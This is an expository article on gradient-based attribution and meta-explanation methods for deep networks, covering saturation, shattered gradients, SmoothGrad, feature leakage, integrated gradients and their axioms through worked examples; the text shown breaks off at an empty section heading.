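# Gradient-based attribution and meta-explanations of deep networks

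## Background: gradients, attributions and meta-explanations

Gradient-based attribution methods score how much each part of a neural network's input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, affects one of the network's outputs. The scores come from derivatives, or from a modified version of the procedure computers use to calculate derivatives. A meta-explanation groups, combines or labels such scores, usually over many inputs, to describe how the model behaves in general. Both belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs.

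Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every number in the model and repeat every step of the arithmetic, so calling it a black box, as people often do, is slightly misleading. But a large model has billions of these numbers, none of them labeled, and repeating the arithmetic only yields the output again. An attribution summarizes that arithmetic in a form a person can inspect, and much of the dispute about attribution methods concerns what the summary leaves out.

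### From an input to a logit

A deep network is a chain of layers. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write it as nested functions, f(x) = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …), where each layer performs a linear step and then a simple nonlinear one. In the linear step, each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the model is being explained.

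A common choice for the nonlinear step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Without such a step, the whole chain would be a single linear function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum, and one list of weights would explain the model for every input. With ReLUs, different units are active for different inputs, which is why researchers usually explain one prediction at a time. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with iris flowers. A linear model separates the species by sepal width at every data point, whereas a nonlinear one uses a mixture of sepal width and sepal length that varies from flower to flower.

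The last layer gives one number, called the logit, to each class the model can choose, or to each token (a word or piece of a word) if the model writes text. A higher logit means more evidence for that class. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum turns the logits into probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "horse", "car" and "boat" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logit for "car" rises to 2, the probability of "horse" drops to 0.47 even though its own logit has not changed. This is one reason to explain the logit instead of the probability. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the explained output as the logit for models with several classes.

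### Gradients and backpropagation

The derivative of a function at a point is its slope there. When a function has several inputs, the partial derivative with respect to one of them is the change in the output divided by a vanishingly small change in that input, with the other inputs fixed. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. For an image classifier, it contains one number for each input value, which measures how sensitive the logit is to that value.

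Computers calculate gradients using the chain rule, by which the slope of a chain of functions is the product of the slopes of its links. Suppose u = 3x − 2, v = ReLU(u) and y = 2v. At x = 1, u = 1, v = 1 and y = 2. Working back from the output, the slopes are 2, 1 (because the ReLU passes its input unchanged) and 3, so the derivative of y with respect to x is 6. This matches a direct calculation, in which raising x to 1.01 raises y to 2.06. At x = 0.5, however, u is −0.5, so the ReLU's output and slope are both zero, and the derivative is zero too.

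Backpropagation applies this calculation to a whole network. After a forward pass computes the output, a backward pass carries the slopes from the output to the inputs, layer by layer. Each ReLU passes the backward signal on if the number that entered it on the forward pass was positive, and sets the signal to zero if that number was negative (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*). In training, engineers use backpropagation to find out how the model's error depends on the weights. For attribution, they hold the weights fixed and differentiate a logit with respect to the inputs. This is attractive partly because a single backward pass covers all inputs, while altering inputs one by one takes a new forward pass for each alteration. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers in the 2010s, altering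 each pixel once would take 50,176 forward passes.

### Attributions, heatmaps and four questions

An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature or internal unit, for one output of a model on one input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define it more narrowly in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, where each score a_i is the contribution of feature x_i to the prediction at an input x, relative to a baseline input x′. They use a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause tacitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. For object recognition, they propose an entirely black image as the baseline.

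A heatmap is an attribution displayed over the pixels or words it scores, often with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones. Inputs with no spatial layout can be shown in a bar chart instead. Samek and colleagues show one for a small network that predicts the compressive strength of concrete. In the chart for a sample with a low prediction, little cement and a below-average age lower the predicted strength, and a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offsets them. The chart is useful only to someone who knows what blast furnace slag is, and any attribution over unfamiliar inputs has the same limitation.

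Readers of heatmaps easily confuse four questions: how sensitive the output is to an input, how much the input contributed to the output, what the model does across a whole dataset, and what would happen if someone actually changed the input.

An output's sensitivity to a feature differs from that feature's contribution to the output. In a grocery bill, the sensitivity to saffron is its price per gram, which is high even for a shopper who bought none. Saffron's contribution to the bill depends on both its price and the quantity bought. Similarly, Samek and colleagues state that a feature receives a large contribution only if it differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to it. A gradient measures only the sensitivity. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, therefore object that sensitivity analysis, which many people use to explain predictions,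 strictly explains a change in the prediction and not the prediction itself.

A model's behaviour across a dataset is hard to summarise because averaging the heatmaps for individual images can hide the features they highlight. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of ships. The wheelhouse counts towards the class "ship" in one photograph and the sails or the bow in another, but the average heatmap highlights the centre of the image because photographers tend to put ships there. Inspecting the heatmaps one at a time avoids this problem, but it requires experts and does not scale.

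Sarpong and Commey hold that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, measure association relative to a chosen reference. They argue that the scores show what would happen under a real intervention only given assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. Researchers can test a model directly by editing an input and running the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut a source tag out of photographs of horses. Such an edit shows how the model responds to the edited input, but not whether an input like that could occur in the world or what else would have changed along with it. The edit is also a separate experiment, which a heatmap can't replace.

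### Clever Hans

When a model gives right answers for a bad reason, this is usually called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited his horse Hans, which appeared to calculate, read and tell the time, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission examined the performances in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse was right in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when the questioner knew the answer, but in at most 10 per cent when the questioner did not. Pfungst attributed even those correct answers to chance.

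Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 2 of the 35 in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the difference. The result showed that Hans needed to see the questioner, but not what he was watching for. Pfungst then watched the questioners and found that they bent slightly forward after posing a problem, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him. To test this, Pfungst made the movements deliberately. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. Pfungst wrote that "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation". It is sensible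 to work in the same order in machine learning, using observation to form a guess about the cue and then an intervention to check it.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the data but has no valid link to it. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that gets right answers by relying on such a feature. Ordinary testing tends to miss this fault because developers usually draw the test images from the same collection as the training images, so both contain the spurious feature. Samek and Müller collect several cases. One model distinguished wolves from huskies mainly by the snow in the picture. Another had not learned dumbbells as separate objects and associated them with the arms that lift them. A third recognised boats by the water, and would presumably fail on a boat on a trailer.

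Water may be a legitimate feature for recognizing boats, since most boats are on water and a person looking at a blurred photograph would use it too. An attribution can show at most that the water affects the score. Someone has to decide whether the feature is spurious, based on what the model is for and where it will run.

### Samek and Müller's division of methods

Samek and Müller sort the methods of explainable AI into four groups. Surrogate methods replace the network near one input with a function simple enough to read. LIME, the best-known of them, samples points near the input, runs the network on each and fits a simple model to the results. It needs no access to the network's internals, but a single explanation took several minutes for the image models of the time. Local perturbation methods examine how the network responds to small changes in the input. Samek and Müller include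 the gradient itself in this group, along with occlusion, which masks parts of the input and records how far the score falls, and searches for the smallest change that makes the score low. Propagation methods send the prediction back through the network by rules that account for its structure. Samek and Müller's main example is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needs one forward and one backward pass. Meta-explanations aggregate individual explanations to find general patterns in the model's behaviour.

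Gradient-based attribution methods are spread across these groups. The plain gradient counts as a perturbation method and LRP as a propagation method. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, is listed as a surrogate method, with a note that it could equally be called gradient-based. The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues puts SmoothGrad in a separate family with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline. The grouping is therefore only a convenience. The two researchers who proposed it also have a stake in it because they helped develop LRP, so their claim that sensitivity analysis is "suboptimal" for current models needs independent evidence.

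Samek and Müller use the term "meta-explanation" for two rather different kinds of method. The first groups the heatmaps for many inputs by similarity, and each cluster stands for a strategy that the model uses on part of the dataset. The second interprets the model in terms of concepts that people already have, either by measuring which concepts a hidden unit responds to or by testing how much a concept chosen by the user matters to a prediction. If a meta-explanation is an explanation of model behaviour computed from earlier explanations, heatmap clustering fits the definition exactly. Concept methods fit less well, because they can start from the activity of hidden units without any heatmap. The same limitations of heatmaps motivate both. A heatmap marks pixels but does not name objects, so a person has to interpret it and may get it wrong. It also does not show whether two marked regions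 matter separately or only in combination.

In its retrospective *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where Müller is co-director, dates the shift from explaining single predictions to explaining how whole models work to about 2018. This is one research community's account of its own history, but it matches the dates of the papers.

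Other authors use the word meta-explanation differently. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, apply several attribution methods to the same prediction and combine their scores, guided by a measure of how well each score's sign matches the model's response to changes in the input. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024), a doctoral thesis, presents a "MetaExplainer" that splits a user's question into parts, runs a suitable explainer on each and puts the results into ordinary language. Combining explainers in this way may make the explanation of one prediction more dependable or easier to follow, but it does not describe the model's behaviour over a dataset.

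### A small function

Real networks are too large to follow by hand, and a function of two inputs is enough to bring out most of the differences between methods:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), at the input (1, 0.5).

It is a complete network with one hidden unit, which has weights −1 and −1, bias 1 and a ReLU activation. The output is 1 minus the unit's activation. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of the same shape to illustrate saturation, where the output has reached its maximum and increasing the inputs no longer changes it. Sundararajan and colleagues use the version with one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The inputs here have unequal values, 1 and 0.5, to show how a method divides credit between them.

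At (1, 0.5) the quantity inside the ReLU is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. The ReLU turns this into 0, so f = 1. At (0, 0) the quantity inside is 1, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so f = 0. Moving in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) gives the following values.

| x1 | x2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | After the ReLU | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
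| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The function f equals x1 + x2 while that sum is below 1, and stays at 1 once the sum reaches 1. On this line, the sum reaches 1 two thirds of the way along, at x1 = 2/3 and x2 = 1/3. Over the last third, both inputs keep increasing but f stays constant.

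## The gradient as a measure of sensitivity

### The plain gradient map

The simplest gradient-based attribution is the gradient itself. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained a prediction by taking the gradient of a class's predicted probability at that input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how steeply. They tried this on a classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species of iris. The gradients at individual flowers showed that *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single feature ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference, because petal size matters for telling both species from *versicolor*.

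Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers, using the logit instead of the probability. They start from a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values. The size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image I₀ the tangent to S at I₀ approximates it, and the tangent's weights are the derivatives of S at I₀. To draw the heatmap, they take the absolute value of each derivative and keep the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. The map measures only sensitivity, so its bright pixels are the ones that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most".

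*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a ball to explain why one might take the gradient's absolute value, which discards its sign. A white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient for "ball", and a dark ball on a bright background has a negative one, so in photographs the sign mostly reflects the lighting. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign is informative and worth keeping. *SmoothGrad* also caps the largest values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. These choices can make two heatmaps of the same gradient look quite different.

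Gradient maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues took the pixels with the highest scores as a sample of the object's colours, used a segmentation program to extend the region, and drew a box around the result. This gave an error of 46.4 per cent in a 2013 localisation contest, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, but they had trained their network only on class labels, not object positions. Finding the object is a poor test of an attribution, however, because if a classifier recognised boats by the water, a faithful heatmap would highlight the water instead of the boat.

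### Saturation

The function f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) shows that an output can be insensitive to inputs that contributed to it. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), both inputs help to raise f from 0 to 1. At (0.6, 0.3) on this line, f is 0.9 and the gradient is (1, 1). At (1, 0.5), the function has saturated and the gradient is (0, 0), because the ReLU is inactive and its slope is zero.

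The gradient (0, 0) correctly describes sensitivity, since f stays constant as x1 falls from 1 to 0.5 with x2 fixed. It is wrong as a measure of contribution, because setting x1 to 0 would halve the output. Baehrens and colleagues noted that their explanation becomes a vector of zeros wherever the probability is flat, and probabilities are flat more often than logits. In a model with two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the gradient is about 25 times smaller for the confident prediction, even if the logits are still rising steadily. Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes this source of flatness, but not the kind in the small function. Integrated gradients are one remedy for that.

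### Shattered gradients

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same units are active and jumps when a unit switches on or off. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how these jumps build up with depth. They made networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights, and calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted gradually, like a random walk, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

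Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and each path whose units are all active contributes the product of its weights. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they share active paths. They assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs. Over L layers, a fraction (1/2)^L of the paths is then active for one input and (1/4)^L for both. The correlation between the gradients is the second fraction divided by the first, or 1/2^L, which is about 0.001 for 10 layers and less than one in ten million for 24.

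Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay. The signal can pass through the ReLU units or along the skip, which is open for every input. Each route contributes 1 to the variance of the gradient, but the skip contributes 1 to the covariance between the gradients at two inputs and the ReLU units contribute 1/2. The correlation is therefore multiplied by 3/4 per layer instead of 1/2, and after 10 layers it is about 0.06. Residual networks, the usual architecture with skip connections, also apply batch normalisation, which rescales the values of each unit to a standard mean and spread. Some also multiply what each layer adds by a small factor β. The correlation then falls only in proportion to 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 when β is 0.1 and 0.1 when β is 1, while a plain network of that depth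 has a correlation indistinguishable from zero. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, supported this prediction. The gradients of a 50-layer residual network kept a visible structure that those of a plain network had lost.

The theory describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. They studied why very deep networks are hard to train and did not examine heatmaps. The formula also exaggerates how much the gradients of two nearly identical photographs differ, because the photographs would share more than a quarter of their active units.

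Smilkov and colleagues observed such fluctuations more directly in Inception, a trained image classifier. They took a photograph, added noise too faint for a person to see, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel as the image changed gradually from the original to the noisy version. The derivatives for red, green and blue changed sharply, even though Inception classified every image along the way correctly. The observation covers only one pixel, so it shows that these fluctuations occur but not how common they are.

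### SmoothGrad

If a heatmap is noisy because the gradient fluctuates from point to point, averaging over nearby points should clean it up. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient map M for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)],

where each ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. A SmoothGrad map therefore costs about 50 times as much as a plain gradient.

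The evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked at 200 randomly chosen images and judged its maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth to compare with. The network might actually rely on the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map, in which case smoothing removes a real finding. They call the explanation based on fluctuating derivatives a conjecture and allow that noise may simply affect some textures more than others. The best noise level also varies from image to image, so the user has to choose it by looking at the results.

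Averaging also changes what is measured, from the sensitivity at the input to the average sensitivity around it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes this as a small loss of precision in exchange for much clearer maps. Averaging does little about saturation. Suppose the inputs of the small function range from 0 to 1, so that σ = 0.2 is the top of the recommended range. At (1, 0.5), the noise brings x1 + x2 below 1 in about 4 per cent of samples. The gradient is (1, 1) in those samples and (0, 0) in the others, so SmoothGrad gives scores of about (0.04, 0.04). Raising σ to 0.5 increases both scores to about 0.24, but many of the samples are then inputs that could not occur.

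Even at low noise, half the sampled values of x1 in this example exceed 1, the top of its range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples and puts the probability of drawing one at up to 12.62 per cent. This figure does not measure how much of a heatmap is wrong. The version of SmoothGrad in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* avoids the problem by keeping each noisy image within the valid range.

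### Adding the same function to every logit

A different objection applies even where the gradient is smooth and far from saturation. It comes from the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that adding the same quantity g to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of each probability by e^g. This holds at each input separately, so g may depend on the input. The altered model gives the same probabilities as the original for every input, but the gradient of each logit is now the old gradient plus the gradient of g. Since g can be any differentiable function, a logit's gradient can be made to look like anything without changing any predictions.

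Suppose a model has inputs x and y and logits 2x and x. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is x, so y has no influence on them. Adding 5y to both logits gives 2x + 5y and x + 5y. The difference is still x, so the probabilities don't change, but the gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5). A heatmap of that logit would now rank y above x, although y cannot affect the classification.

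The obvious reply is to explain the difference between two logits, whose gradient is (1, 0) in both models because the added function cancels. This also suits a question people often have, which Samek and Müller phrase as why an image is classified as a car and not as a truck. However, someone has to choose the class to compare with, and a model with a thousand classes offers 999 choices. The added function also cancels in the gradient of the training loss. A single logit has the advantage that it does not change when only a rival class changes, but the softmax argument shows that, because of this independence, it can also change when no probability does.

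Srinivas and Fleuret show that loss gradients also have a weakness. Adding ε·sin(mx) to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its slope by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, this tiny change in the loss alters the gradient by up to 10. Adding the same term to a logit difference would distort its gradient too. SmoothGrad would average out the distortion, which is perhaps a better argument for the method than the look of its maps.

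The two constructions show that such functions can exist, but not that training produces them. The logit gradients of trained networks have considerable structure, which the argument makes harder to explain. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that a class's logit also roughly estimates how probable an image is among images of that class, so its gradient reflects the data more than the decision. To test this, they trained versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra loss terms that improved or worsened this implicit estimate. They then replaced the pixels that had the lowest gradients with the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. Gradients from the model with the improved estimate were better at identifying dispensable pixels, and gradients from the model with the worsened estimate were the worst.

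More surprisingly, the improved model's gradients were also better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. An explanation of a model ought to fit that model best, so this supports the view that logit gradients pick up regularities of the images. The cause of the improvement is unclear, however. Smoothness alone might be responsible, since a network trained only with a penalty on large gradients did about as well. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients or use them only on models trained in one of these two ways.

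### Feature leakage

A network's gradients can highlight pixels that barely affect its predictions, although most users of gradient maps assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption on images made of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Networks trained on these images were right 99.99 per cent of the time. Blanking out the square pattern changed almost no predictions, so the networks were clearly using the digit, but their gradients highlighted both blocks.

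Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images, which they called feature leakage. To test this, they made a second dataset in which the digit is always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on it highlighted the digit but not the pattern. The pattern was the same in both datasets, so its appearance cannot have caused the highlighting in the first dataset.

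A function of two inputs shows the same effect. Let f = x1 + x2, and let the signal arrive sometimes in x1 and sometimes in x2. At (1, 0) the whole output comes from x1, but the gradient is (1, 1), because a signal in x2 would have counted just as much. For data of this type, with many possible positions for the signal, Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a solution whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal can occur and zero elsewhere. This solution is of the kind that training tends towards. Unlike the sum, such a network is flexible enough to single out the right position. They also trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on ten inputs, five of which could carry the signal, and found equal gradients on all five.

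Nobody knows which pixels a model uses in real photographs, so they used a less direct test. They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient and made two new datasets, one keeping only the top-ranked pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked. Then they trained a new network on each and compared accuracies. For a simple network on photographs of house numbers, the top-ranked pixels were more useful whatever fraction of the pixels was kept. On pictures of clothing, the ranking was mostly no better than chance. For residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels were more useful whenever less than 40 per cent of each image was kept. This test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used, so the block images are stronger evidence.

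Adversarially trained networks behaved much better. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image in the way that most increases the model's error, and teaches the model to classify it correctly anyway. On the block images, the gradients of these networks highlighted only the digit. On all four real datasets, their top-ranked pixels were more useful than their bottom-ranked ones, and the gap widened as the permitted alterations grew. Shah and colleagues leave open why this happens. A plausible reason is that adversarial training penalizes a model for reacting to faint marks in the empty position, and the leaked gradient measures that reaction. The result is of limited help for explaining an existing model, since adversarial training produces a different one.

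A gradient that shows leakage can still be related to the model. Shah and colleagues point out that plain gradients pass simple randomisation tests that several methods with more attractive heatmaps fail. The ordinary networks on the block images may well be sensitive to faint digit strokes in the wrong block, and if so, the gradient is an accurate measure of that sensitivity. It does not, however, show which parts of a given image the model used, and readers who interpret it that way will be misled.

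### Directions the data never take

Each partial derivative holds the other inputs fixed, but in real data inputs often move together. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) examines the extreme case, a series in which the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first, x2 = δ·x1. It compares two models:

f₁ = β·x2 and f₃ = β·x2 + γ·(x2 − δ·x1).

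The bracket in f₃ is zero for every series that can occur, so f₁ and f₃ make the same forecast for all of them. But the derivative with respect to x1 is 0 for f₁ and −γδ for f₃. With β = 1 and γ = δ = 0.5, both models forecast 1 for the input (2, 1), but their gradients are (0, 1) and (−0.25, 1.5). In the preprint's test, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both gave x1 a score of 0.25 under f₃, and integrated gradients gave it 0.20. Training cannot remove the extra term, because it has no effect on any training example. Taking the difference of two logits answered the softmax argument, which concerned models that agree on all inputs. It does not help here, because the outputs of f₁ and f₃ differ away from the data.

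The preprint concludes that the correct score for x1 is zero, on the principle that two models which agree on all the data should get the same attribution. This is debatable, because if a sensor failed and x1 changed by itself, f₃ would give a different forecast from f₁, and an engineer would want to know. The preprint's second principle is that an input should score zero if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known. In this example each value determines the other, so x1 and x2 would both score zero, and nothing would be left to account for the forecast. The example also uses a pair of linear formulas rather than a trained network, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how large it is in practice.

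As one remedy, the preprint proposes differentiating only along directions in which the data can vary. Here that means raising x1 by 1 and x2 by 0.5 together, which increases both forecasts by 0.5, so the two models no longer differ. However, this gives a single number for the two inputs jointly, with no basis for dividing the credit between them. The remedy is also harder to apply to photographs, because nobody has an exact description of the directions in which real images vary.

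## Contributions measured from a baseline

### Gradient times input

To turn sensitivities into contributions, gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, giving feature i the score x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as the natural extension of a practice from linear models, where users multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to explain a prediction. For a linear model, the scores add up to the output minus the bias.

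Multiplying the gradient by the input treats the slope as constant all the way from zero, but in a deep network the gradient gives the slope only near the input. For the function f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the slope is constant from zero to (0.6, 0.3). The gradient there is (1, 1), so the scores are 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to the output of 0.9. At (1, 0.5), the function has saturated, so both scores are zero although the output is 1.

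### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues keep the multiplication but replace the gradient at the input with the average gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A feature's score is its change from the baseline multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line. For the small function and the baseline (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 1) over the first two thirds of the line and (0, 0) over the last third, so the average slope is 2/3 for both features. The scores are 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 and 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3. They add up to 1, the rise in the output.

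In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum. It divides the line into m equal steps, computes the gradient at the end of each step and multiplies the average of these gradients by x − x′. With m = 5, the gradient of the small function is (1, 1) at three of the points and (0, 0) at two, which gives scores of 0.6 and 0.3 and a total of 0.9 instead of 1. With m = 20, the scores are 0.65 and 0.325, and the total is 0.975. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with the actual difference in output and to add steps if the two differ. This comparison checks the numerical integration but does not show that the individual scores are meaningful.

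Researchers used integrated gradients to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule had identical attribution scores despite having different neighbours. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it treated these atoms alike. They also found that, in a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer, presumably because of a chance pattern in the training questions.

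### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by axioms because they did not trust the available experiments. If the output hardly changes when someone alters the highest-scoring pixels, the attribution may be wrong, but the model may also be behaving oddly or the altered image may be unlike anything in its training data. They could not think of a test that separated these causes. Their axioms are conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet:

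- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero score. Despite its name, this axiom is about contributions.
- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity(b), also called dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend has a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input have the same attributions, however differently their layers compute it.
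- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity(a) because of saturation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which modify the backward pass, violate implementation invariance. Integrated gradients satisfy all six properties. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the small changes in f along the line from the baseline to the input gives the total change.

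Kinks, where a function's slope jumps, are an exception. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give the example of max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The whole line between them lies on the kink x1 = x2, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so integrated gradients are undefined. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how the programmer wrote the maximum. If a program sets ReLU's slope at zero to zero, ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives scores of (0, 1), whereas the equivalent formula ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives (1, 0).

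Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties are also a problem. At (1.01, 1) the whole score goes to x1, and at (1, 1.01) it all goes to x2. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the attribution can change abruptly like this in networks with ReLU or max functions, whereas a smoothly varying gradient limits how fast the attribution can change.

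### Paths and the Shapley value

A straight line is only one path from the baseline to the input. Any other path also gives an attribution, if one adds up each feature's slope times its movement along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. Two simple paths change one feature at a time. In the small function, moving x1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and moving x2 afterwards adds nothing. Moving x2 first raises the output to 0.5, and moving x1 then adds the other 0.5.

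Averaging a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could move from the baseline gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players.

| Baseline | Route | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight line (integrated gradients) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | x1 first, then x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | x2 first, then x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
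| (0, 0) | Average of both orders (Shapley value) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Straight line (integrated gradients) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five attributions are complete. The four that start from (0, 0) disagree because the two inputs are partly redundant. Together they add up to 1.5 units where 1 is enough, and the surplus comes from whichever input moves last.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree when both inputs are necessary rather than redundant, as in min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the full score of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input and so determines the output. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because the output stays at zero until both have moved from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

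One reason to prefer integrated gradients to the Shapley value for deep networks is that it takes less computation. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which features can be switched from the baseline to their actual values. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one order takes about 10,000 runs of the network. The Shapley value also uses images in which some pixels come from the photograph and the rest from the baseline, and these may look like nothing in the training data. Integrated gradients avoids such mixtures by following a straight line from a black image to the photograph, but the very dark versions of the photograph along that line may also be unfamiliar to the network.

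### Do the axioms leave only one method?

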